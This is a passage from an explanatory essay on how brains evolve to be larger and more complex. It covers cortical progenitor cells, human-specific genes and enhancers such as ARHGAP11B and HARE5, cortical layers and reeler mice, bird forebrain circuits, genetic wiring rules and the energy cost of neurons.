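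Rakic's scheme must also include some progenitors that leave the cavity and divide further out, where, according to Kelava and colleagues, most cortical neurons originate. Biologists call these cells basal progenitors, and the ones that resemble radial glia are basal radial glia. A mouse has few basal radial glia, and they are generally used up when they divide into neurons. In humans they multiply first, and some of their daughter cells multiply as well. This gives the human embryo a second stage of multiplication, which is only rudimentary in the mouse.

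### Ten doublings

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brains and counted the nuclei of the neurons. They found about 14 million neurons in the mouse cortex and about 16 billion in the human cortex, which is about 1,140 times as many, or 10.2 doublings. If every progenitor in a mouse embryo doubled ten more times before neuron production began, and the rest of development was unchanged, the mouse's cortex would have about as many neurons as a human's. The extra doublings would take five days if each took 12 hours.

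A change in what the daughter cells become could also have a large effect. If a share *p* of the daughters remain progenitors, each round of division multiplies the number of progenitors by 2*p*. The number stays constant if *p* is 0.5, but if *p* is 0.6 it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and is about six times as large after ten rounds (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

Real primates take longer than this suggests. David Kornack and Rakic reported in 1998 that progenitors in a macaque's cortex take up to five times as long to divide as those in a mouse. They still complete at least 28 rounds of division while producing neurons, compared with 11 in the mouse, because neuron production lasts about two months in the macaque and about six days in the mouse. Not every round doubles the number of progenitors, since many daughter cells stop dividing. A primate's larger cortex therefore depends on a long pregnancy,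 which involves a change to the mother as well as to the embryo.

The doubling calculation also predicts poorly when the speed of division changes. In 2015 Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene involved in brain growth. National Geographic reports that the mice's neural stem cells divided every 9 hours instead of the usual 12. Over three days that allows eight rounds of division instead of six, so simple doubling predicts four times as many cells. The brains were only 12 per cent larger than those of mice with the chimpanzee version, according to Duke Today's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015). Not all progenitors double in every round, and those that divide faster can also turn into neurons earlier, which uses up the supply.

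### A protein that keeps progenitors dividing

In *Regulation of Cerebral Cortical Size by Control of Cell Cycle Exit in Neural Precursors* (2002), Anjen Chenn and Christopher Walsh tested the effect of *p* directly. They engineered mice whose progenitors made a shortened form of β-catenin, a protein whose functions include relaying signals for a cell to keep dividing. Cells cannot break down the shortened form in the normal way. A larger share of these progenitors divided again instead of turning into neurons. The cortex gained so much area that its normally smooth surface folded, but it did not thicken. Rakic's hypothesis predicts this result for extra divisions in the first phase.

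Chenn and Walsh reported in 2003 that the mice had larger forebrains and produced more neurons, but that the arrangement of their brain cells was distorted. They did not test whether the animals learned better. Their experiment is the clearest evidence that one change early in development can greatly enlarge a cortex. It also suggests that such a large change, made alone, disrupts the cortex's structure.

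### A gene that only humans have

Evolution made gentler changes in our own lineage, and biologists have copied some of them into animals. The best studied is *ARHGAP11B*, which arose when part of an older gene was duplicated after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* describes the first experiment in which researchers switched the gene on in parts of the cortex of mouse embryos, which then produced more basal progenitors. In half the cases the cortex also folded, according to the review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

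Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, repeated the experiment in ferrets, whose cortex is naturally folded. Unlike in mice, basal radial glia multiplied markedly, and neuron production lasted longer. The gene's effect therefore depends on which progenitors the animal already has.

Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, then put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with a smooth cortex. They included the gene's own human promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when and where a cell uses it, so that the fetuses would make roughly natural amounts of the protein. The fetal cortex grew larger, began to fold, and had more neurons in its upper layers. No marmoset with the gene was born, so the experiment provides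 no evidence about behaviour. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, said in Medical Xpress' *Human brain size gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* (2020) that studying fetuses first was ethically required because the gene might affect brain function after birth.

The marmoset was also an unusually favourable animal for this experiment. Kelava and colleagues argue that marmosets descend from larger monkeys with folded brains, and that their embryos still have as many basal radial glia as those of species with folds. If so, the human gene may have restored folding to a lineage that had lost it. They think mice may have lost folding too, since mice still have a few basal radial glia, had large relatives that are now extinct, and have at least one living relative with folds, the capybara. Fossils rarely preserve brain folds, so the argument rests mostly on reconstructing ancestors from living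 species. If they are right, the mouse is a poor stand-in for the starting point of human evolution, because its small, smooth cortex may be a reduced version of something larger.

Adult mice with the gene do exist. Mouse Genome Informatics, a database of mouse strains and their traits, lists the effects in animals that made the protein at natural levels:

- Their embryos had about 50 per cent more dividing basal progenitors midway through neuron production.
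- As adults they had a larger cortex, with extra neurons in the upper layers and none in the deep ones.
- The cortex never folded, so the folding in the first experiment may have come from unnaturally high amounts of the protein.
- They performed normally in a maze that tests spatial memory and in a test of learned fear.
- When the experimenters moved the rewarded place in an automated cage, they made fewer errors than ordinary mice in learning the new one.
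- They were less anxious.

One improvement among several unchanged abilities is a weak result, because an experimenter who runs many tests will sometimes find a difference by chance. The reduced anxiety also makes the improvement harder to interpret, since a calmer mouse may explore more and notice sooner that the reward has moved.

Researchers cannot run these experiments on human or chimpanzee embryos, so they use organoids, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that the gene ARHGAP11B doubled the number of basal progenitors in chimpanzee tissue, and that blocking its function in human tissue reduced them to the chimpanzee level. This is strong evidence that the gene affects the number of progenitors, but weaker evidence about the size of a finished brain, because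 organoids stop developing long before that stage.

### Four changed letters of DNA

Most of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees lie outside genes. Some are in human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that barely changed in other mammals and then changed quickly in our lineage. Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* reports about 3,000 of them. One of these regions, HARE5, is an enhancer, which means it raises a gene's activity but doesn't code for a protein itself. Its target gene, *Fzd8*, codes for a receptor in the same signalling pathway as β-catenin, so the changes in HARE5 slightly adjusted a pathway that Chenn and Walsh had strongly activated.

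The 2015 mice had the human or chimpanzee sequence added to their own DNA. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (Nature, 2025), Jing Liu, Silver and colleagues replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version, which is a better test because the sequence sits in its natural place. These mice's brains grew 6.5 per cent larger than those of ordinary mice, according to The Debrief's *Human DNA Spliced into Mice Caused Them to Grow Abnormally Large Brains*. Only four of the DNA-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee versions matter, and each increases the enhancer's activity.

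The referees' reports, which Nature published with the paper, show how hard such small effects are to interpret. One referee of the first draft put the enlargement at 2 to 3 per cent and called it "extremely mild". Another put the gain in cortex size at about 6 per cent and the gain in neurons at 12.5 to 21.9 per cent. The first referee objected that the team had measured neurons as a share of all cells, which could also have risen because other cells were missing. The team recounted neurons per unit of area and again found more of them, with no significant change in the supporting cells.

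The team also recorded brain activity in adult mice and found that different cortical regions were less synchronised in the mice with human HARE5. They interpret this as greater independence between regions, but the referee suggested that it might reflect lost connections. Liu and colleagues then counted synapses in one sensory area and found the usual number, but conceded that each neuron might have fewer synapses because there were more neurons. The two interpretations imply very different things about the mice's abilities, and The Debrief reports that the researchers have not yet determined whether the mice think or remember any better.

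HARE5 is also an example chosen because it had an effect. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* notes that other groups put human accelerated regions into mice and found no defects they could attribute to them. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis*, have since linked another region, HAR1984, to cortical expansion. Still, the typical human accelerated region may well have no measurable effect on brain size.

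### Whether parts of the brain can change separately

All these experiments enlarged the cortex, but a brain also has a cerebellum, a brainstem and many other structures. If development ties their sizes together, selection for a better cortex also enlarges the other structures, and the animal has to sustain the extra tissue.

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued in 1995 that the parts of the mammalian brain largely grow in step with the whole. According to Willemet's *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* (2012), they found that overall brain size accounts for more than 96 per cent of the variance in the size of the brain's parts across mammals. Their developmental explanation, which they called "late equals large", is that structures finish producing neurons in roughly the same order in every species, and a brain grows larger when the whole schedule lasts longer.

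Stretching the developmental schedule enlarges late structures most because progenitor cells multiply by doubling. Suppose the progenitors of an early structure double ten times and those of a late one fifteen times. If the schedule becomes 20 per cent longer, the early structure gets two extra doublings and becomes four times as large, while the late structure gets three and becomes eight times as large. The neocortex develops late, so on this account any large mammalian brain will have a large cortex, and selection need not have favoured the cortex in particular.

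Robert Barton and Paul Harvey replied in 2000 with the opposing view, mosaic evolution, in which selection can enlarge one structure or connected system by itself. They compared primates with insectivores (shrews, hedgehogs and their relatives) and found that a primate's neocortex is about five times as large as an insectivore's after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly connected structures had changed size together, independently of the rest.

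The two sides used the same measurements, and both sets of results can be true because brain size can explain 96 per cent of the variance and still leave large differences between species with brains of the same size. Mammalian brains range in size by a factor of 100,000. Suppose the sizes of a structure have a standard deviation of one power of ten across species. If brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance, the remaining 4 per cent leaves a standard deviation of √0.04 = 0.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.6. Two species with brains of the same size could then easily differ twofold in one structure. Finlay and Darlington regard two- to threefold differences as consistent with their theory, but a doubled cortex might greatly affect an animal's behaviour.

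Willemet re-examined the question with 376 species and eleven brain structures. A single factor, essentially brain size, again explained 95 per cent of the variance. But how the structures grew relative to one another differed between groups of mammals, so the way development links them has evolved. In monkeys and apes, the size of the neocortex rises as the size of a core of deeper structures to the power 1.32, so a species with a core ten times larger has a neocortex about 21 times larger. In lemurs and their relatives the exponent is 1.12, and the neocortex is only about 13 times larger. In three of the six bat families he tested, the structures did not differ significantly in how fast they grow.

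### Breeding for one region

A breeding experiment can test whether one brain region is able to change size separately from the others. Comparisons between species cannot settle this, because a region that has not changed separately may not have been under selection to do so. In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size in the guppy* (2021), Stephanie Fong, Niclas Kolm and colleagues bred from guppies whose telencephalon was large, or small, for the size of their brain. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which in mammals includes the neocortex (fish have none). After four generations, it had become substantially larger in one group and smaller in the other, while the other brain regions had not changed.

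The earlier guppy lines were bred for the size of the whole brain, and the brain regions kept their proportions. The results differ because the breeders selected for different traits. Guppies evidently have some genetic variants that enlarge the whole brain and others with local effects. Selecting for total brain mass favours variants that enlarge the whole brain, since these add the most mass. Selecting for the brain's proportions favours variants with local effects and gives the others no advantage.

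The result shows that selection can change the size of one region separately from the rest of the brain. It does not show how large the difference can become, because the change achieved in four generations is well within the twofold difference that Finlay and Darlington allow. Zegni Triki and colleagues (2023) found that guppies with a larger telencephalon were better at reversing a learned choice, restraining an impulse and remembering something for a short time. Séverine Buechel and colleagues had found in *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test* (2018) that females from the lines with larger brains overall were also better at reversing a choice, so it is not clear that enlarging one region helps more than enlarging the whole brain.

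Wild guppy populations also differ in the relative volumes of their brain regions. Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (2022), in *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, measured five regions in 360 fish from 18 populations in Colombia, where guppies have lived only since the 1930s, and found differences in all five. Food and surroundings may explain some of these differences, because the researchers measured wild-caught fish and did not raise their offspring under the same conditions. They found no connection between brain size and the activity of *Angiopoietin-1*, the gene that differed between the laboratory lines, but they checked only a few fish from each of four populations.

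### Growth driven by selection on another trait

If development links brain size to other traits, brains can also grow because selection favours one of those traits. The breeder's equation extends to cover this. For brain size *b* and one other trait *f*, it becomes

change in b = (G_bb × β_b) + (G_bf × β_f)

Each β is the effect of a trait on the number of offspring when the other trait stays fixed. G_bb is the additive genetic variance of brain size. G_bf is the genetic covariance between *b* and *f*, which is positive if the variants that increase *f* also tend to increase *b*. Even if β_b is zero, brain size increases from one generation to the next if G_bf and β_f are both positive.

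Mauricio González-Forero (2024) argues in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* that the human brain tripled in size because brain size was genetically correlated, late in development, with the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. In his mathematical model, an individual divides its energy at each age between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain acquires skills, which bring in food and so supply energy for further growth, while fertility depends on the follicles. Starting from australopithecine brain and body sizes, the model reproduces those of seven species of the human lineage without direct selection for brain size. The correlation arises only under particular conditions, including a challenging environment and knowledge that seems to accumulate through culture.

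Large brains are still useful in the model, in the ordinary sense of the word, because they help an individual get food, and the energy from food produces the follicles. Their direct effect on fertility is zero only in the sense that a larger brain adds no offspring if the follicles are held fixed. Reproducing the fossil sizes shows only that the model's explanation could be right, and a model with direct selection for intelligence might fit as well. The correlation the explanation depends on isn't universal, since female guppies bred for larger brains produced fewer young.

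Even so, the model makes the fossil record weaker evidence of the value of intelligence. How fast skulls grew depends on both terms of the equation, so it cannot show how much a slightly better brain contributed by itself.

### How far size behaves like a single dial

A change to one gene or enhancer can enlarge the cortex slightly by making progenitors divide for longer. The embryo makes the extra neurons, moves them into place and connects them using the system it already has. Genetic changes can also shrink the brain. Deleting the mouse's own HARE5 enhancer made its brain 5 to 10 per cent smaller, and people who inherit two broken copies of the gene *ASPM*, which progenitors need to divide normally, can have brains less than half the usual size, generally with intellectual disability.

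The comparison fails, first, because there are several controls with different effects. Extra early divisions in β-catenin mice spread the cortex sideways, *ARHGAP11B* adds neurons mainly to the upper layers, and the guppies' telencephalon can change without the rest of the brain. Second, no single control has greatly enlarged an animal's cortex without damage. HARE5 enlarges it by 6.5 per cent, and β-catenin enlarges it much more but leaves the tissue disordered.

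Evolution could have greatly enlarged the brain by combining many small changes. If their effects multiplied, tripling a brain would take about 18 changes as large as HARE5's 6.5% (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.065), and the roughly 3,000 human accelerated regions could include that many. It is unknown whether the effects do multiply. Silver's team recommends studying how HARE5 interacts with the other regions as a next step.

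## Cortical layers and connections, and what changing them would take

No known genetic change that enlarges the cortex also adds a layer to it. For example, *ARHGAP11B* adds neurons to upper layers that mice already have. A new layer would change the cortex's architecture, so it would test premise 2 (the claim that selection cannot freely set the features of a brain) better than a change in size would.

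The number six is partly a convention. Theodor Meynert divided the cortex into layers by their types of cell in 1867, and anatomists have proposed anywhere from three to nine, according to Guy and Staiger (2017), in *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*. The usual description, which *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* gives in more detail, runs from the surface inwards:

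- Layer 1 has few cell bodies. It consists mostly of fibres and the upper branches of neurons that lie deeper.
- Layers 2 and 3 send signals to other areas of the cortex.
- Layer 4 receives most of the signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays information from the senses.
- Layer 5 sends output to deeper parts of the brain and, from the motor cortex, to the spinal cord.
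- Layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus.

*Neocortical Lamination* (Shepherd and Rowe, 2017) sorts the neurons by where they send their output, and the resulting groups only partly match the layers. Neurons that connect only within the forebrain are in every layer from 2 to 6. Those that reach the brainstem and spinal cord are only in the lower part of layer 5, and those that signal to the thalamus are only in layer 6.

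The embryo builds the layers from the inside out. Progenitor cells produce the deep-layer neurons first, and each later wave migrates past the earlier ones, so the youngest neurons end up near the surface, just below layer 1. Cells close to the surface release reelin, a protein that guides this migration. Reptiles and birds do not build their forebrains in this order, according to *Molecular Pathways Underlying Projection Neuron Production and Migration during Cerebral Cortical Development*.

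### Cortical layers and network layers

A signal can pass through the same layer of the cortex repeatedly, whereas in the simplest artificial networks it goes through each layer once. Input from the thalamus excites layer 4, which excites layers 2 and 3, which in turn excite layer 5. Neurons in all these layers also excite their neighbours, and layer 6 signals back to the thalamus, which feeds layer 4 again. According to *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, the standard diagram of this circuit gives more weight to excitation from within the cortex than to input from the thalamus. Many neurons also span several layers. Guy and Staiger point out that most of the cortex's large neurons have branches that pass through layer 4, so neurons whose cell bodies lie in other layers receive thalamic input directly.

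The chain of cortical areas is a closer counterpart to a network's depth than the layers within one area. As *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes, the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 each have all six layers. The upper layers of one area send signals forward to layer 4 of the next, and the deep layers send signals back to earlier areas. A signal going from V1 to V4 therefore passes through three copies of much the same circuit. Nobody can assign its path a fixed number of steps, because signals loop within each copy.

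Engineers have built networks on this model. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) presents CORnet-S, a vision network that is deliberately shallow because the brain's path from the eye to the area that recognises objects is short. Its recurrent connections feed a stage's output back so that the same units can process it again. Its designers measured depth as the number of layers along the longest forward path. The equivalent in a brain would be the number of stages from area to area.

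Even the comparison between cortical areas and network layers is loose. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) matched each visual area of the mouse cortex to the layer of a trained network that responded most similarly to images. All the areas matched layers near the middle, whereas later areas should have matched deeper layers if the areas formed a chain like the network's layers. The mouse's visual areas may work largely in parallel, or the measure may be too coarse to tell them apart.

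### Whether evolution can add a layer

Evolution has already added layers to the cortex. Reptiles have a three-layered cortex, as do two parts of the mammalian brain, the olfactory cortex (which processes smell) and the hippocampus (which is important for memory). Shepherd and Rowe infer that the common ancestor of mammals, reptiles and birds, which lived about 320 million years ago, had three layers too. *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience* reports that every living mammal, and no other animal, has a six-layered neocortex. The change was therefore presumably complete before the platypus's lineage separated from that of other mammals. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, dates that split to between 166 and 186 million years ago. Evolution thus had some 130 to 150 million years to turn three layers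 into six, though it may have needed far less.

How it did so is uncertain, because neurons do not fossilise. Luzzati (2015), in *A hypothesis for the evolution of the upper layers of the neocortex*, proposes that the deep layers correspond to the old reptilian cortex and that the upper layers are new. He identified a type of cell by its active genes and found it in layer 2 of both the neocortex and the olfactory cortex of mammals. A reptile had similar cells in its olfactory cortex but none in its dorsal cortex, which corresponds to the neocortex. Luzzati suggests that a neighbouring part of the mammalian brain reused the genetic programme that builds olfactory cortex. Shepherd and Rowe favour the same idea, and add that fossils of mammals' ancestors show a larger olfactory cortex accompanying the first growth of the brain. If they are right, evolution gained several layers by switching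 on an existing programme in a new place, which is a much smaller genetic change than inventing the layers from scratch.

The plan has been stable ever since. Mahon compares mammals whose brains range from under 0.1 grams in a pygmy shrew to over 9 kilograms in a sperm whale, and finds their types of neuron and basic circuits remarkably consistent. The layers' proportions vary, however. Motor cortex has only a rudimentary layer 4, and layers 2 and 3 are thicker in primates. Some layers have also split. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, show that layer 4 of a vervet monkey's primary visual cortex consists of three distinct bands, so counting each band separately would give eight layers there. Whether that is an added layer depends on the definition, but it shows that selection can subdivide the cortical sheet.

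An entirely new layer, with a function of its own, would need more:

- a new type of neuron, which requires some newborn cells to switch on a combination of genes that no existing type uses
- a stage of development at which progenitors make these cells, since the time when a neuron forms determines how deep it settles
- signals that stop the cells at the right depth and keep others out
- partners, which means that axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) must grow to the new cells from elsewhere, and the new cells' own axons must reach useful targets.

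A mutation that supplied only the first of these would produce neurons that use energy without contributing anything, or that disrupt the surrounding circuit. Selection would tend to remove it before the rest arose. A local optimum could keep mammals at six layers in this way, as in the earlier example of two mutations that help only together.

There are two reasons to doubt that the trap is so deep. First, a new type of neuron can begin as a variant of an existing type, inheriting its timing, position and synaptic partners, and then diverge gradually while remaining useful. Second, position matters less than the list implies, because neurons can work in the wrong place.

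### A mouse without layers

The best evidence for this comes from the reeler mouse, a mutant that arose by chance in an Edinburgh laboratory colony and cannot make reelin. Early studies described its cortical layers as upside down, since later-formed neurons seemed unable to get past earlier ones. But more recent work has found neurons of most types scattered through the whole depth of the cortex. Guy and Staiger report that the primary area for touch has no layers.

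The mice's neurons are nearly normal in number, gene activity and firing patterns. Axons from the thalamus take an unusual route, climbing at an angle to the surface before turning and growing back down, but they mostly connect to the neurons that would have formed layer 4, wherever those lie. These connections are somewhat weaker than usual, and the cortex compensates by amplifying the signal more.

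Reeler mice stagger because the mutation also damages the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and many die within weeks of birth. The survivors do surprisingly well in tests that allow for their poor coordination. They explore a new enclosure in the dark with their whiskers and find hidden food by smell. In a maze with eight arms, they begin worse than ordinary mice but catch up with training. They learn as quickly as other mice to swim towards a platform marked by a striped pattern, and they remember it months later. *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional* reports normal basic vision and an orderly map of the visual field on the cortex. The mice did worse than ordinary mice on the most demanding test, telling apart stripes of different orientations.

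Guy and Staiger conclude that "layers as such have no function" in processing information, though they allow that layers may have other uses, such as saving wiring or synchronizing signals. Axons find most of their targets even without layers. This counts against the analogy in *Molecular Pathways Underlying Projection Neuron Production and Migration during Cerebral Cortical Development*, in which layers help axons find their targets as shelves help a reader find a book.

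The conclusion goes further than the experiments, which mostly tested seeing, touching and simple learning. A mouse that can find a platform might still fail at something harder, as the deficit with striped patterns hints. But that deficit may come from the missing reelin rather than the missing layers, because reelin also affects synapses in adult animals. Guy and Staiger describe a way to separate the two effects by removing reelin only from adult mice, whose layers have already formed normally. Such mice are slightly less anxious, as reeler mice are, so that trait probably comes from the missing protein. In 2017 Guy and Staiger knew of no similar comparison for the senses. Researchers also use reeler mice to study epilepsy and a human disorder of cortical folding, so the mutation is not harmless. Still, *Whisking Behaviour Reveals Stronger Evidence of Habituation in Homozygous Reeler Mice*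 agrees that a high-performance brain probably doesn't need layers, and cites birds as well as reeler mice.

A single mutation can remove the layers of the cortex, and the animal can still live and learn. Scattered neurons can also connect to the right partners, so a new type of neuron could presumably become useful first and acquire its own layer later. In that case, selection would not need all four items on the list at once.

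### Birds

*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* reports that crows and their relatives make tools, plan for future needs and reason about causes. Parrots are comparably clever, and neither group has a neocortex. Most neurons in a bird's forebrain lie in clusters called nuclei, and anatomists long took this as a sign of a primitive brain.

Stacho and colleagues looked for regular structure in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls. They shone polarised light through slices of pigeon brain to see which way the fibres ran, and injected both species with tracers that spread along axons. In the regions that process sight, hearing and touch, they found fibres crossing at right angles and a circuit that repeated from column to column, much as in the cortex. Elsewhere the fibres formed an irregular patchwork, including in the region that functions like the prefrontal cortex,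 which supports planning and self-control in mammals. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* confirms that this region lacks the columns of the cortex.

Birds therefore seem to do some of their most sophisticated thinking with tissue that has no layers. This assumes that crows and parrots, which Stacho and colleagues did not examine, resemble pigeons and owls in this respect. In the owls, but not the pigeons, the band of the visual forebrain that receives input from the thalamus was split into an inner and an outer part. Stacho and colleagues connect this split with the owl's sharp, three-dimensional vision. Owls and monkeys, whose lineages separated 320 million years ago, have apparently each evolved a subdivided input layer in a visual area.

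Birds and mammals would be better evidence that intelligence isn't a fluke if they evolved their circuits separately than if they inherited them from a common ancestor. Stacho and colleagues think that the ancestor probably had a simple version of the circuit, which both lineages kept. *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience* describes earlier evidence for this view: the neurons of layers 4 and 5 have counterparts in birds with the same active genes.

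More recent work has mostly favoured separate evolution. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the circuits were inherited from a common ancestor, embryos should build them from the same part of the brain and in the same order. In birds, reptiles and mammals, one group of neurons in the circuit receives input from the thalamus, a second combines signals and a third sends the results out. The team marked newborn neurons in chick embryos at three stages and compared the sequence with those of mice and geckos. In one of the chick's two main sensory regions, the neurons that receive input form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. That region also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain than the mouse cortex does. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude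 that the circuits evolved separately and came to work alike.

Two comparisons of chicken cells with those of other animals give more mixed results. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but that excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged in most of the forebrain. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compares the stretches of DNA that control gene activity, and finds that excitatory neurons from one part of the bird forebrain most resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. This fits Luzzati's idea that the deep layers are older.

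The reasoning from embryos is also weakened because where a neuron starts does not always determine what it becomes. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that two regions of the chicken forebrain that begin in different places become much alike in gene activity late in development. Birds and mammals probably did not evolve intelligence wholly independently, since they share inhibitory neurons, but they seem to have evolved much of the rest separately, and only mammals evolved six layers.

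### How a few genes specify many connections

A complete list of the cortex's connections would not fit in the genome. Suppose that each of the 16 billion neurons in a human cortex makes 5,000 synapses, which is the right order of magnitude, for a total of 80 trillion. Specifying one target among 16 billion neurons takes about 34 bits (log₂ of 16 billion), so the list would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most six billion bits, which is too few by a factor of about 450,000. On the same assumptions, even a mouse's list would be about 300 times too long for its genome.

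Genes can specify wiring rules for types of neuron. If the brain had 200 types, a table giving how readily neurons of each type connect to neurons of every type would have 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries. At one byte each, that is 40 kilobytes, in a genome with room for 750 megabytes. The figures are illustrative, and no gene contains such a table, but they show how much shorter a description becomes when it refers to types rather than individual neurons. The same rules work for any number of neurons, which helps explain why selection can enlarge a cortex without redesigning its wiring.

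The embryo applies these rules chemically. The tip of a growing axon has receptors for proteins that attract or repel it, and cells along the route release these proteins, guiding the axon in stages. Gradients in protein concentration then mark its destination. In 1963 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that if one protein fades from front to back across a sheet of cells and another from side to side, every point on the sheet has its own pair of concentrations. Axons from the eye can use such gradients to settle in the right order, and biologists have since identified proteins, called ephrins, that work this way. A handful of genes can therefore arrange a map with a million axons. At the destination, surface proteins help the axon distinguish between types of cell. Twenty such markers, each present or absent, could label about a million (2²⁰) types. Electrical activity fine-tunes the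 connections by strengthening some synapses and eliminating others.

In the reeler mouse, thalamic axons still find suitable neurons by some property of the neurons themselves, even though the neurons' depth in the cortex no longer indicates which ones are suitable.

Because the brain is wired by rules, selection can make some changes easily and others not at all. A mutation that alters a marker can redirect a whole class of connections at once, wherever that type of neuron occurs. Shepherd and Rowe describe what may be the most important case. In the ancestors of mammals, the cortex influenced movement mainly through a series of relays. Mammals evolved a layer 5 neuron whose axon runs directly to the brainstem and spinal cord, giving the cortex a direct connection to nearly every level of the nervous system. But no mutation can adjust one synapse among trillions, because the genome does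 not specify synapses individually. Learning has to adjust them during each animal's lifetime. Engineers similarly leave the strengths of individual connections in an artificial network to training.

The same types of neuron recur across the cortex, so a genetic change that helps one area may harm another. This effect, called pleiotropy, probably limits rewiring more than any lack of room in the genome does.

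### Whether another layer would help

Nobody has produced an animal with an extra cortical layer, so there is no direct test of what the layer would do. Indirect evidence suggests it would do little by itself. Mice, cows and humans have the same six layers, so the number of layers cannot explain their differences in ability. The splits in the visual input layer of monkeys and owls probably serve vision, not intelligence in general. If a new layer did help, the benefit would most likely come from a new type of neuron with new connections, and evidence from the reeler mouse suggests that such neurons would not need their own layer.

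Mammals have varied much more in other respects. *Neuron Names* gives about 42 neocortical regions for the mouse and more than 180 for the human. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* links greater cognitive ability to the larger number of cortical columns in humans and to the expansion of layers 2 and 3 in primates. These are only correlations, and the total number of neurons increased at the same time, but thicker upper layers do contain more of the neurons that connect cortical areas.

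Evolution has added layers to the cortex, although perhaps only once on a large scale, and mammals then became far more intelligent without adding any more. "Evolution cannot add a layer" is therefore a poor example of premise 2. An engineer who makes a network deeper is doing something closer to what evolution did when it multiplied the areas of the cortex.

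## What a larger brain costs an animal

An animal has to grow every neuron it adds, connect it to others, and feed it. The more resources this takes, the more likely it is that small brains stayed small because their size was an advantage.

### Energy

The brain takes 20 per cent of the energy that the body uses at rest in humans and about 9 per cent in other primates, according to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012). *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) gives a share of 3 to 5 per cent for most mammals. Neurons need so much energy because they signal by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through their membranes, and then have to pump the ions back.

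Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimate that a brain uses 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, an average across rodents and primates. On this rule, a brain's energy use depends on its number of neurons, not its weight. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, would use 516 kilocalories a day. That is probably too high, since *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) gives the brain's power as about 15 watts, or 310 kilocalories a day.

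Energy use per neuron also varies widely within a brain. *From fossils to mind*, a review, reports that the human cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10 per cent of its energy, while the cortex has about 20 per cent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 per cent of the energy. A cortical neuron therefore uses roughly 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, and an animal that enlarged only its cortex would need far more energy per added neuron than the average.

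A mouse's metabolism could not come close to supplying a human brain. By Kleiber's law, a mammal of *M* kilograms uses about 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day at rest, or 4.4 for a 25-gram mouse. Even at Hofman's lower figure, a human brain needs 70 times that. An animal with such a brain must have a much larger body, which itself needs more food and takes longer to grow.

Humans have large brains but don't use much more energy at rest than other primates of the same size. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler concluded that some other organ must use less. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis is that the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, shrank as the brain grew, and that our ancestors could manage with a smaller gut because they ate food that was easier to digest. According to Scientific American's *How Did Human Brains Get to Be so Big?*, a group at Duke University has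 since proposed that the energy came from muscle instead.

Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2011 on 191 samples from 100 wild and captive mammals. They found no correlation between brain size and gut size, but mammals with larger brains tended to have less body fat, most clearly among wild animals and females. They suggested that an animal can protect itself against hunger either by storing fat or by using a larger brain to find food that others miss.

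This result rules out the gut trade-off as a general law of mammals, but the gut may still have shrunk to free energy for the brain in one lineage. Guppies bred for larger brains did have smaller guts, perhaps because a few generations were too few to evolve another way of supplying the extra energy. Over millions of years, animals can evolve several other ways. Luppi and colleagues note that our ancestors came to use more energy in total than other apes do, so they may not have needed to save all the energy for a larger brain elsewhere in the body. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* lists three main hypotheses about how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains and reports that none of them holds for every group.

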